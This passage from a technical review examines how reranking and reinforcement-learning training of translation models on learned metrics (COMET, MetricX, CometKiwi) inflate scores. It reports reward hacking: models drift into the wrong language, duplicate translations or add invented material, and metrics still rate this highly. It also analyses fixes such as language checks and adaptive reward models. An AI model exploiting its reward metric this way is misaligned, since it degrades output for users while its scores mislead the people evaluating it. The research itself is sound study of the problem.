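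No one rated the Icelandic translations, but the Chinese text is still good evidence of degradation, because it is useless to someone who needs Icelandic. The example is less clear-cut than the averages, since the single sample was already barely intelligible Icelandic. But it is still an instance of the rare, overrated candidate that a long list is more likely to contain.

### Whole documents

Most of these studies select sentences or short passages one at a time. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (Mrozinski, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used three translation models to generate up to 32 translations of whole documents and paragraphs between English and Japanese. It judged them with automatic metrics, so it can't show whether readers would agree.

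CometKiwi accepts at most 512 tokens of source and translation together, too few for a long document. SLIDE therefore splits the document into windows of a few sentences, scores each window with CometKiwi and averages the scores. Using these scores to choose among candidate translations raised the average BLEURT score by 2.00 points with two candidates and by 5.09 with 32. For the longest documents, with 512 to 1,024 source tokens, the gain with 32 candidates was 2.34 points.

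For shorter documents, giving CometKiwi the whole text at once worked better than scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores. Scoring sentences separately requires matching each one with its source sentence, which fails when the translation merges or splits sentences.

The study also tested two ways of prompting a language model, Gemma 3, to score the candidates. Asking for a score from 0 to 100 worked about as well as the best learned metrics. Asking for a list of major and minor errors and adding up penalties worked much worse. With one of the translation models, reranking this way lowered the COMET score of the selected document from 72.6 without reranking to 71.3 with 32 candidates. Mrozinski and colleagues explain that a nonsensical translation may get only one major error, while an understandable one with several flaws gets a penalty for each. Adding a category of critical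 errors with a very large penalty reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Degradation, or only overstatement?

In several of these studies, a metric's score rose while human ratings fell. This happened when COMET-QE alone was used to select translations, when BLEURT was used to select from a weak model's samples, and in the six significant cases with Gemini 1.0 Pro.

MetricX predicts MQM penalties from 0 to 25, so its scores can be compared directly with the annotators' to check for overstatement. MBR decoding with MetricX reduced the average penalty from 1.58 to 0.66 by MetricX's own scores, while the annotators' average went from 1.52 to 1.59, which isn't a significant change. MetricX's scores clearly overstated the improvement, but the annotators' averages don't show that quality degraded for the six language pairs as a whole.

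A metric used for selection can exaggerate even a real improvement, as MetricX did for the successful ensemble that included it. The ensemble's gain over greedy decoding was 0.49 points on MetricX but 0.25 in the annotators' scores. This comparison is approximate because the MetricX averages cover 14 language pairs and the annotators' scores cover only six of them.

COMET has no such common scale, but we can compare its gain with the difference that annotators usually notice. MBR decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 0.022, again averaged over 14 pairs. Lavie and colleagues estimate that a smaller gain, 0.017, usually accompanies a significant difference in human scores. But in the two pairs where people rated these translations, they found no significant difference. Two pairs are too few to be sure, but this suggests that a COMET gain from selecting with COMET reflects a smaller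 improvement in quality than the same gain from a better translation model.

### Why the results differ

How the system draws its candidates matters at least as much as how good the translation model is. A weak model leaves more room for improvement, and both Tan and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues found their largest gains with small models. But Freitag and colleagues' small model got much worse. They sampled from the model without restriction, so a very improbable word could turn up at any point. Fernandes and colleagues used beam search for their small models and, for their large ones, nucleus sampling, which considers only the most probable tokens at each step. When they tried unrestricted sampling, even the better selection methods usually scored below the baseline on automatic metrics.

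Restricting the samples removes much of the nonsense, but Kovacs and colleagues also excluded very improbable tokens, and selection by a single metric still performed poorly in their study. Gemini 1.0 Pro's bad candidates were often plausible sentences with the wrong meaning, like the one about stock. Such candidates are hard to exclude by their probability, and a metric that rewards fluency can easily give them too high a score.

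The effect of **list length** is harder to judge. The human evaluations used between 30 and 1,024 candidates, but each study had people rate the output at only one length, except for Tan and colleagues, who used 1 and 1,024. If quality peaked at 16 candidates and then declined, none of these studies would have detected it. Automatic metrics can't settle this, because scores from a learned metric related to the one used for reranking may keep rising after quality has peaked. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues try to predict which sentences will benefit from more candidates, but they also measure the benefit with automatic metrics.

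The choice of metric affected translation quality even when the samples were the same. With Gemini, annotators rated MBR decoding with COMET above MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET in both language pairs where they rated all three. But COMET is still weak on numbers and names, and in these two pairs MBR decoding with COMET was no better than greedy decoding, which needs only one translation and no metric. With the large English–German model from WMT 2019, it was no better than beam search. Combining several different metrics gave more reliable results than using any single one, both with the 2022 translation models and with Gemini.

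## Why a second metric does not settle the matter

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers who select translations with one metric often check the result with another. While preparing their WMT 2026 entry, for example, Wu and colleagues used a version of CometKiwi to choose among translations by GPT-4o mini, then reported the COMET and MetricX scores of the chosen ones. The second metric plays no part in the selection, so its score should be free of the winner's curse, but only if the two metrics make different mistakes.

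Pombal and colleagues call the problem metric interference. Normally a metric $M$ scores a system's translation $h(x)$, perhaps against a reference $r$. Under interference, some metric $M'$ has already influenced that translation:

$$\hat q = M(x,\; h(x; M'),\; r)$$

$M'$ can be $M$ itself or a metric that shares $M$'s errors. Interference is direct when a system uses $M'$ to choose among finished translations, as in best-of-N selection and MBR decoding. It is indirect when $M'$ affects the translation model's weights, for example when developers use it to filter the training data.

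### How shared errors carry over

Suppose we select with metric $A$ and evaluate with metric $B$. Each equals true quality plus an error that is unrelated to quality, and the two errors have the same variance $\sigma_E^2$ and a correlation of $c$. If everything is jointly normal, picking the highest $A$ from $N$ candidates raises the three averages by

$$\Delta A = a_N\,\sigma_A, \qquad \Delta B = a_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c\,\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_A}, \qquad \Delta Q = a_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_A}$$

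where $a_N$ is again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal values. The table shows the gains with eight candidates when both metrics correlate with quality at 0.4, in standard deviations of quality.

| Correlation between the errors | Gain in $A$ | Gain in $B$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 2.06 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 3.56 | 3.56 | 0.57 |

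With unrelated errors, the usual advice works perfectly. But a correlation of only 0.2 is enough for $B$ to double the apparent improvement.

Translation metrics probably share errors, since developers train most of them on similar ratings with similar architectures. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on individual translations. If the two were equally accurate and had unrelated errors, each would need a correlation of about 0.87 with true quality to produce that figure. COMET's pooled correlation with annotators on the English–German data from WMT 2024 was 0.58. Noise in the human scores explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

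Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, looked for translations on which five automatic scorers disagreed sharply, and counted which two were at opposite extremes. Three were metrics trained on human ratings, and two were language models acting as judges. A trained metric and a judge were at opposite extremes about 16,000 times per pairing on average, compared with about 11,000 for two trained metrics and 9,600 for the two judges. This suggests that scorers of the same kind share errors, because it is hard to see why they would both be right more often than scorers of different kinds.

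### One selection, many scores

Pombal and colleagues tested interference with the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, a language model specialised for translation. They drew 20 candidates for each source in the WMT 2023 test set and chose one by MBR decoding. These are the results for English–Chinese. Lower MetricX scores are better, and both xCOMET and MetricX were computed with a reference translation.

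| Method | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |

Someone who selected with COMET would report an improvement if they checked with MetricX, a slight decline with BLEURT, and a large decline with chrF.

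The fall in chrF does not by itself show that quality fell, because chrF penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference. BLEU does the same, and in Freitag and colleagues' study it fell while the translations improved.

Pombal and colleagues compared COMET and chrF segment by segment to see where the disagreement came from. They first looked at an improvement that no metric had influenced, from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 to the 70-billion version, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. That share fell to about 63% when MBR decoding with COMET replaced greedy decoding in the smaller model. For about a third of segments, COMET rose while chrF fell, and the opposite almost never happened. Where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. According to earlier research they cite, people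 would normally prefer a system with such a lead 95% of the time, but they warn that this rule doesn't hold under interference.

Selecting with BLEURT produced a similar but weaker shift in COMET's scores. In English–Chinese, COMET scored the translations higher than one would expect from their chrF scores, although its average fell slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06. In the other three directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, selecting with BLEURT raised COMET by 0.13 to 0.32 points.

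This comparison relies on chrF, so the same pattern would appear if COMET were right and chrF scored good paraphrases too low. Pombal and colleagues therefore also used human scores from WMT 2024. They compared GPT-4 and the larger Tower-v2, which used MBR decoding with COMET, each with the same four other systems. For a given difference in human scores, COMET scored Tower-v2 higher relative to those systems than it scored GPT-4. This is better evidence that COMET's scores were inflated, although the two systems differ in more than their decoding. It also doesn't show whether selecting with BLEURT inflates COMET relative to human judgment.

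Checking with a language model may not help if a language model also made the selection. Pombal and colleagues tried two judges based on language models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, for MBR decoding in Chinese-to-English translation. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved InstructScore's, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore had the same effect with the roles reversed.

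If shared errors raise related metrics together, a fall in a related metric is more informative than a rise. The small drop in BLEURT after selection with COMET is therefore a stronger reason for concern than the large drop in chrF, and the improvement in CometKiwi offers little reassurance.

### Filtering the training data

Indirect interference seems to distort scores less. Pombal and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2, a small general language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version got a random sample, and the others got the examples that CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX scored highest without a reference translation. Even the two most similar metric-based selections shared only about 3% of their combined examples.

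For English–Chinese, each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But the leads over the other filtered models were small compared with the gain over random data. Reference-free xCOMET scored the model trained on its own selection at 74.75, the other two filtered models at 73.81 and 73.23, and the model trained on random data at 69.47.

In the two directions into English, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection did best on all nine scores that Pombal and colleagues computed, including those from xCOMET and MetricX. If a metric scores a model trained on another metric's selection higher than one trained on its own, its bias toward its own selection can't be very strong. This is good evidence that CometKiwi was the best filter for these directions, though no one rated the translations.

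Filtering is probably less harmful because nobody picks the model's outputs for their high scores. The model would have to learn a flaw from many training examples before it could exploit the metric's weakness. Filtering can still do harm. In English–German, filtering with xCOMET raised the reference-free xCOMET score from 61.23 to 63.00, but COMET fell from 69.34 to 65.46 and chrF from 50.75 to 39.61. Better paraphrasing would not easily explain an 11-point drop in chrF together with a clear drop in COMET.

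### Tower-v2 at WMT 2024

The 2024 competition tested the usual advice to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one it optimises. The Tower-v2 entry used MBR decoding with COMET, while the organisers' automatic ranking, AUTORANK, averaged two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. Tower-v2 came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but it did not come first in all of them in the human ranking.

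The metrics erred in the same direction and with about equal statistical confidence. Pombal and colleagues calculated soft pairwise accuracy for all pairs of systems that included Tower-v2. In English–Icelandic, it was 0.7781 for COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. Because this measure compares p-values, the identical results almost certainly mean that all four metrics ranked Tower-v2 above every competitor with near-total statistical confidence. Adding more such metrics to the average would not have changed the result.

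### The preliminary and final rankings of 2025

For 2025 the organisers made AUTORANK more varied. It combined MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, that scored translations without a reference. For each metric, let $x_s$ be the average score of system $s$, and let $Q_{25}$ and $Q_{100}$ be the 25th percentile and the highest of these averages. The organisers put the metrics on a common scale by computing

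$$z_s = \frac{x_s - \text{median}(x)}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

The $z_s$ values were then averaged over the metrics, and the result was converted so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. Leaving the lowest quarter out of the denominator of $z_s$ keeps one very poor system from making the others look alike.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the results might be biased towards systems that rerank their candidates. They had added language models to the evaluation partly to reduce this bias, but some participants had used the same prompting method to train their systems.

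One of them was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it using a larger version of xCOMET and another language model as judge, and AUTORANK included metrics closely related to both. AUTORANK ranked it first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later evaluated. The table compares its AUTORANK place with its final human ranking in six of those pairs. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and only machine systems are counted in the rankings.

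| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Its place | Best system according to annotators | AUTORANK of that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 2nd | Algharb, 88.4 | 4.2 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 2nd | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.7 | 3.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 2nd | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.4 | 4.4 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 5th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.8 | 2.5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 7th | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.8 | 2.5 |
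| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 13th | GPT-4.1, 77.0 | 6.7 |

Over the 15 pairs, its median place was fourth out of about 18, which is very good for such a small model. It had the highest human score of any machine system only in Korean, and its lead there was not significant. AUTORANK clearly overstated its quality, but this doesn't show that training on metrics made its translations worse.

Comparing two related entries comes closer to separating overstatement from degradation. CommandA-WMT appears to be a version of Command A adapted for the competition. In the eight pairs where annotators rated both, AUTORANK always placed the adapted version higher, and annotators gave it the higher score in six. In the other two, annotators scored the original slightly higher in Czech–German (86.8 against 85.6) and far higher in Egyptian Arabic (74.0 against 34.6). The adaptation may have involved much besides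 metrics, but in Egyptian Arabic the version with the better automatic score clearly produced much worse translations.

The ranking for Egyptian Arabic was so poor because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, an error that QE metrics would probably miss, as Kocmi and colleagues point out. Interference therefore doesn't fully explain the ranking. The GPT-4.1 judge, whose prompt named the target language, did much better. Its five highest-scoring systems were the same five that annotators rated highest, though in a different order. AUTORANK lost this information by averaging the judge's scores with those of metrics that strongly favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT. Even the judge gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 out of 100, where annotators gave it 3.2, so its scores identified the better systems but understated the size of the problem.

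AUTORANK also determined which systems people evaluated. The organisers took the eight best small open systems and filled the remaining places in order of AUTORANK. An entry that scored poorly on metrics could therefore miss human evaluation, even though people might have rated it highly. For the 2026 competition, WMT (2026) announced that there would be no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones. That competition therefore has no preliminary ranking to compare with its human results.

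### Correcting the score instead of replacing it

Pombal and colleagues propose a method called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the interfering metric's score would have been without interference. It needs no human ratings. For the WMT 2024 data they applied it as follows:

1. They took translations that Tower-v2 had produced by greedy decoding, without COMET's influence, and scored each with COMET, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
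2. For each language pair, they trained a random forest (an average of many small decision trees, here 1,000) to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
3. They scored every competing system's translations with the four other metrics and had the forest predict a COMET score for each translation.
4. They averaged the predictions for each system and ranked the systems by these averages instead of by their real COMET scores.

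Suppose MBR decoding selects a mistranslation that COMET overrates. The predicted COMET score will be low if the other four metrics score the mistranslation low, and too high if they also overrate it. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the biases of several metrics to dilute each other.

The next table shows soft pairwise accuracy for pairs of systems that include Tower-v2. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. AUTORANK here averages the same four metrics that MINTADJUST uses.

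| Score used for ranking | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| AUTORANK | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

COMET agreed with annotators better than any of the three other learned metrics, even though Tower-v2 had used it to select its translations. Switching to one of the others, as is usually advised, would have made the ranking slightly less accurate.

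Against all systems, MINTADJUST is on average only 0.0001 more accurate than uncorrected COMET. Accuracy rose from 0.5477 to 0.6023 in English–Japanese but fell from 0.8138 to 0.7154 in English–Ukrainian, and that fall cancelled nearly all the gains in other languages.

The advantage against strong systems is 0.0071. There are about three such comparisons in each of 11 language pairs, so completely reversing one confident but wrong verdict would raise the average by about 0.03. The improvement is about a quarter of that, which is too little to show that the method works.

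The choice of input metrics makes a larger difference. When Pombal and colleagues used only reference-based metrics and trained the forest on translations from all the other systems, accuracy against all systems rose to 0.8656. This may be a real improvement, but it is the best score among the 18 combinations they tried on the same data, so the winner's curse applies here too.

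## What happens when a translation model is trained on the metric

Filtering training data with a metric influences a translation model only indirectly. Developers can also train the model directly to score higher on the metric. The model translates a source text several times, the metric scores the translations, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model and more source texts.

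### Why training can go further than selection

Training on the metric changes what a model generates, whereas best-of-N selection only chooses among its existing outputs. Suppose a model produces eight translations of each source, trains on the highest-scoring one, and learns to reproduce such winners perfectly. In the next round, each of its eight translations is equivalent to the best of eight from the original model, so the highest-scoring one is equivalent to the best of 64. The tenth round's winner would be equivalent to the best of about a billion.

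Suppose also that 0.1% of the original translations have a fault that the metric always scores highest. Their share would then grow as follows.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty translations | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% | 98% |

Someone reading a sample of outputs could easily miss the fault in the first round or two. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, so the fault grows more slowly. But a model also applies what it learns from one source sentence to all the others, which is how the hotel review that Yan and colleagues found could become the translation of more than a thousand different sentences.

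Liu, Ouyang and colleagues give another extreme example in *Mending the Holes* (2026). They trained a small language model on MetricX's QE score, and it eventually wrote every translation twice. The version of MetricX they used also accepts a reference, which follows the translation in its input. Liu and colleagues think the second copy passed for a reference that matched the translation perfectly. Such a candidate would rarely reach a reranker, because ordinary translation models almost never produce one. The larger models in the study did not learn to repeat their translations.

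### One round of GRPO

Much of the recent work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. In each round, the model samples a group of $K$ translations of a source, often eight, and the metric gives each one a reward $r_i$. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each translation is above or below the group's average:

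$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the group consists of the three versions of the outbreak sentence.

| Translation | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "predictably" | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| "on cue" | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| "with announcement" | 0.75 | −1.34 |

Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

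where $\rho_i$ is a translation's new probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. Making "predictably" more probable and "with announcement" less probable both increase the sum. The clip function gives no further credit once a probability has changed by 20% in the desired direction, which keeps each round's change small.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in reward can count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.804, 0.801 and 0.795 would give the same advantages as rewards of 0.84, 0.81 and 0.75, although the smaller differences may be mostly noise in the metric. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) reports that the rewards within a group become nearly equal late in training, and adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation so that noise is amplified less. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are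 zero and only the last term of the formula has an effect, as *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

The last term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the current model and the starting one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.01. At a KL divergence of 10, about as much as best-of-60,000 selection produces, the penalty is only 0.1, while a translation one standard deviation above its group's average has an advantage of 1, so the model can still change by a very large amount. A larger $\beta$ would hold the model closer to its starting point, but it would restrict improvements as well as exploitation of the metric, because the penalty depends only on how far the model has moved.

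### Early results with BLEURT and QE models

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained four translation models to score higher on BLEURT. For each source, they generated ten translations with beam search, then trained the model to raise the probability of the highest-scoring translation relative to the lowest-scoring one.

| Translation into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
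|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

Crowd workers compared translations from before and after training for every language except Romanian, with 50 comparisons per language and three workers for each. They judged against the reference translation, since most couldn't be expected to read the source. The trained models won 24% of comparisons on adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and lost 22%. They won 23% and lost 17% on coverage (whether any meaning is missing), and won and lost equally often on fluency.

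In about 150 comparisons, the trained model led by three on adequacy and by nine on coverage. Shu and colleagues conclude that training improved both, but either lead could be due to chance. The results are better evidence that training on BLEURT did not ruin the translations. Even in Japanese, where BLEU fell by eight points, the trained model won 26% of the adequacy comparisons and lost 29%. Taking candidates from beam search instead of random samples may have helped.

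With a QE model as the reward, developers can train on any text in the source language. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the procedure described at the start of this section, drawing eight samples per source and training on the highest-scoring ones for 10 or 20 rounds. They trained Llama 2, a general language model, and NLLB, a multilingual translation model, each on one set of languages with plenty of data and one with less.

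When COMET-QE was the reward, its score rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four settings. The worst result was for NLLB on the languages with less data. The next table shows BLEURT and COMET scores before and after training in that setting.

| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
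| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

When He and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found many in the wrong language. This is convincing evidence that quality fell, even though nobody rated the translations. The average COMET score still rose by 2.4 points, almost entirely because of a 16.5-point jump in Czech–Ukrainian. COMET and COMET-QE share errors, so COMET was a poor check on this training.

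For a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky, COMET-QE scored a correct English translation at 2.84, a German one at 4.58, and an English one that added an invented list of drinking rules at 5.60. Outputs in the wrong language or of the wrong length were rare early in training but sometimes became common near the end, much like the faulty translations in the idealised calculation.

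### Adding checks to the reward

He and colleagues then added two simple checks. If a program identifies a translation as being in the wrong language, or if its length relative to the source is outside a set range, its reward becomes minus infinity:

$$r^{+}(x, y) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ fails a check} \\ r(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model trains only on the winner of each group of eight translations, so a translation that fails a check can't influence it unless all eight fail. With the checks, average BLEURT in the worst setting rose from 59.4 to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. For Llama 2 on the languages with less data, where training had worked well without the checks, they made almost no difference (69.5 with them and 69.6 without).

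Professional translators compared Llama 2's translations before and after training with the checks. They rated the trained model's translation as better or equally good for 92.5% of English–Chinese sentences and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. Because these figures include ties, they show that the translation seldom got worse, but not how often it improved. People did not rate any model trained without the checks, or any translations from the setting where the worst failures had occurred.

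The checks miss a fluent sentence of the right length that says something different from the source. Liu and colleagues try to catch such errors with a reward called WALAR, which also checks whether the words of the source and the translation correspond. A multilingual language model turns each word into a vector, and a program pairs up words with similar vectors. If a source of $m$ words and a translation of $n$ words have $a$ pairs, the word-alignment score is

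$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{a}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{a}{m}$$

Added material lowers $P$ and omissions lower $R$. The total reward is $20F$ plus MetricX's QE score, which runs from −25 to 0 here. A translation in the wrong language gets −25 regardless of its other scores.

The word-alignment score also has a weakness, because it counts a word copied from the source as a match. To stop the model from mixing languages, Liu and colleagues use another program to remove foreign passages before computing the score.

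They tested each part of the reward by training LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter model for about 100 languages. The BLEU and xCOMET averages below are for translation out of seven languages. Any output in the wrong language scores 0 on xCOMET.

| Training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| QE score only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
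| QE score and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference | 0% | 62 | – | – |

Training on the QE score alone clearly made the model much worse, and a language identification program is enough to detect the decline. The KL penalty, applied throughout, did not prevent the collapse.

It is less clear whether the language check was enough by itself. It raised xCOMET by 5 points but lowered BLEU by 3, and Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to translations that add material. Adding word alignment brought the average translation length close to the reference's and raised BLEU above its starting value, while xCOMET hardly changed. This supports their explanation, but no one rated the translations produced without word alignment.

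Training LLaMAX using WALAR with the full reward improved its translations, as judged by both people and a language model. People preferred the trained model's translations to the original's in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and the original's in about 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and about 10%. The average score Gemini 3 Flash gave the translations across more than 1,400 language directions rose from 57 to 67.

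The metrics may still overstate how much the model improved. Liu and colleagues also used the WALAR reward to select the best of 32 translations, then trained the model once on those selections. This produced 70% of GRPO's gain in BLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET. Much of GRPO's additional improvement therefore appears only on a learned metric that probably shares errors with MetricX.

### Combining several rewards

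Combining rewards can fail if one of them varies much more than the others. GRPO normally adds the rewards and then computes the advantages from the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$, so the advantages correlate at 0.98 with the more variable reward and only 0.20 with the other. The model can then gain most by improving the more variable reward, even if the other gets worse.

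Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is translation $i$'s score on reward $k$. In the example, each reward now has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantages.

They trained small language models to produce accurate, readable translations, measuring accuracy with BLEURT and, for English–Chinese, readability with TRank. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 learned to exploit TRank by writing in languages other than Chinese. The next table shows the effect of separate normalisation and of a large TRank penalty for text that isn't Chinese. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

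| Training of Llama 3.2 | Not in Chinese | BLEURT | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 0.69 | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| GRPO with language penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| MO-GRPO with language penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | 74.0% |

The increase from 14.7% to 68.7% is direct evidence of degradation. The judge's preferences are consistent with this, but there was no human evaluation. The language penalty and separate normalisation worked about equally well on their own, and combining them helped only slightly more.

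The failure depended on the model as well as the rewards. Qwen2.5, trained the same way, lost only 0.02 on BLEURT, and the judge slightly preferred the trained version to the original. In English–Japanese, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.66 to 0.62 for the Japanese model Sarashina, but the judge preferred the result 66% of the time, perhaps because it was easier to read. So when readability is also a goal, a lower BLEURT score doesn't always mean the translations got worse.

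Normalisation balances the rewards but doesn't correct their errors. With a single reward, MO-GRPO's formula is the same as ordinary GRPO's, so it couldn't have helped Liu and colleagues when they trained on MetricX alone. It also offers little protection against a fault that all the rewards miss. In one English–Japanese example, the model trained with GRPO simplified the English sentence instead of translating it, and BLEURT still scored the output 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a real Japanese translation.

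Researchers often add a word-matching metric, such as BLEU, to a learned one, such as COMET, when training a translation model. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Translation with Thought* that when they trained with only COMET or CometKiwi as the quality reward, that score rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They say the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. When they used the sum of BLEU and COMET instead, both scores rose.

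This is weak evidence of degradation, because only BLEU fell, and BLEU can fall even when translations improve. Its recovery doesn't prove much either, because the new reward included BLEU. Copying source words would be a real fault, but Ye and colleagues don't measure how often it happened.

*PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward, the sum of CometKiwi and either BLEU or chrF++, and gives −1 to outputs that run past the length limit. The model translates a source and then edits its own translation, and the reward for the first draft is the average reward of its edited versions. Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred its translations to those of a model trained without the editing stage. Both models were trained with the combined reward, so the comparison can't show whether adding a word-matching metric prevented degradation.

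The English–Turkish results suggest that the combined reward did not prevent overstatement. The table compares the paper's 8-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model.

| Model | CometKiwi (in the reward) | chrF++ (in the reward) | xCOMET (not in the reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8-billion model | 59.3 | 44.8 | 63.0 |
| After training | 68.1 | 48.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.1 | 56.2 | 77.8 |

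The small model caught up with DeepSeek on CometKiwi, but it was still 4 points behind on xCOMET and 8 points behind on chrF++, even though the reward included chrF++. Training most likely raised the CometKiwi score by more than it improved the translations. Since xCOMET is related to CometKiwi, even the 4-point gap may understate the difference in quality.

### Changing the reward model

A reward model that is reliable at the start of training may become less so as the translations change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *RIVAL* with Chinese–English video subtitles. They trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of Qwen2.5, the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to improve, and it was right 99.5% of the time. When they trained Qwen with it, the reward kept rising, but GPT-4o's ratings of the translations rose at first and then fell. Some translations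 contained material that was not in the source.

The high accuracy was misleading because the reward model had seen only Qwen's original mistakes. It could recognise those but not the new ones Qwen learned during training. RIVAL therefore updates the reward model between rounds. It collects the current translation model's outputs, adds some from earlier rounds, and trains the reward model to score GPT-4o's translations above them. The translation model then trains against the updated reward model.

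| Version of Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o's rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Trained to copy GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
| Trained with the original reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Reward model updated once | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Reward model updated twice | 3.53 | 66.5 |

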